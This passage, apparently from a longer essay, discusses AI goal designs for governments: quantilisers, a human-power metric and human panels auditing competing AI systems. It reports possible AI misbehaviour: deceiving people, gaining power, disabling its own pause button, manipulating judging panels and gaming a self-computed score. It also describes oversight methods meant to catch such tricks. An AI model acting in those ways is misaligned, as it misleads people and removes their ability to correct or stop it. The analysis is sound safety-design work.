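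A government would also need a base distribution it could trust, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. Past budgets are an obvious source, but they include whatever harm past governments routinely did. If lobbyists could add proposals to the distribution, they could fill it with versions of the policy they wanted.

Repeated choices are another problem. With q = 0.2, each yearly budget can be up to five times as likely as it would be if officials chose it, so a particular sequence of ten budgets can be up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as likely. A series of individually normal budgets could therefore lead to an outcome that officials would almost never have reached. The quantiliser could choose whole ten-year plans instead, but that would require knowing how likely officials were to produce each plan.

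Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that optimising less strongly would significantly reduce performance and probably wouldn't be a cost-effective safeguard. A quantiliser can't choose anything that people would never choose, so a government that wanted new ideas from its AI would lose many of them. I still expect many voters would accept that loss when the AI is choosing a budget, but a government that feared falling behind its rivals might not.

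### Giving people power instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would change the goal itself. Their AI would try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. For each possible goal, V is the probability that a person would achieve it if she tried. Her power is

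W = log₂ X, where X = V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + … .

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Suppose ζ is 2. If Ann can choose between two goals and be sure of reaching either, X is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, X is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is 0.

The formula also allows for human error. If people get confused when they have too many options, each extra option lowers their chance of getting what they want, so the AI has a reason to stop adding them. The AI also considers goals that people have given up on, so the measure avoids the problem of adaptation in life satisfaction surveys. For example, a woman who can't leave the house alone is counted as having less power, even if she no longer hopes to do so.

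To combine people's power at one moment, Heitzig and Potham use

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η,

where η is slightly more than 1, which discourages the AI from sacrificing too much power now for more power later. The AI then maximises the discounted total of U over time, but only "softly", which means that it usually picks better actions without always picking the one with the highest score.

The fractions give more weight to people who have little power. Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose between two goals, so the sum in brackets is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI takes away Ann's choice, her term rises to 1 and the sum exceeds 1 however much power Ben gains, so his gain alone can't justify her loss. Gains to several people can, however. If Cal also starts with two goals, the sum is 1.5. Leaving Ann with one goal and giving Ben and Cal eight each lowers it to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In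 a country of millions, the law would still need to set a minimum to protect people like Ann.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person. The person was trying to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know which square she wanted. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows the goal can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world.

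They acknowledge that their formula could also produce unwelcome behaviour. The AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more goals. It might do research that only it could understand and so become more powerful than the people it was helping. It might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful. They call for independent experts to look for further flaws.

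The measure has two more weaknesses as a welfare proxy. Someone can have many options and still be lonely or grieving. The AI also calculates each V from its own model of the world, so it produces the score it is optimising. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could give the AI a convenient but inaccurate model. If a government used this measure, a separate agency should estimate people's options, for instance by checking whether they could change jobs, move house or see a doctor.

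### Letting AI propose and people judge

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, suggested another division of labour in his February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People would provide a small amount of careful judgement, and AI systems would use it to make a very large number of decisions. He wants an open competition, in which anyone could enter an AI system, rather than a single AI in charge. People would judge a sample of the questions to decide which systems to rely on.

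Suppose a ministry has 10,000 grant applications. Competing AI systems each rate all of them, and then a human panel draws 100 at random and studies them closely. The system whose ratings come closest to the panel's decides the rest. Because the sample can't be predicted, each system has to rate every application carefully. If one system gets worse, another can replace it. Peter McCluskey's method for choosing a welfare function uses a jury in much the same way.

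The design makes the panel's judgement the new proxy. A system wins by predicting what the panel will approve, which may differ from what is good for people. It also has an incentive to change the panel's mind if it can. The results on persuasion suggest that the panel shouldn't chat with the competing systems. It could instead read short written cases and reward rival systems for finding false claims in them. A few well-chosen frauds would probably still go undetected, as with any random audit.

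The timing of the panel's judgement also matters. The Google DeepMind researchers describe work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained AI agents to seek approval for each step without rewarding them for what happened much later. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up a trick that would work only after many steps, and the method prevented such tricks in their tests. But the panel has to recognise a good step before seeing its results, which will be hard if the AI understands the policy much better than the panel does.

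One reader of the LessWrong post proposed the opposite order, in which whoever set a goal would decide after the deadline whether the policy had really met it, and could reject a policy that had met it only technically. A factory that met its target by making a few enormous nails would fail. But traders would have to predict this person's verdict, and anyone with money on the outcome would have a reason to bribe or persuade her. A randomly chosen panel would be harder to bribe, but it still couldn't judge harm that hadn't appeared by the deadline.
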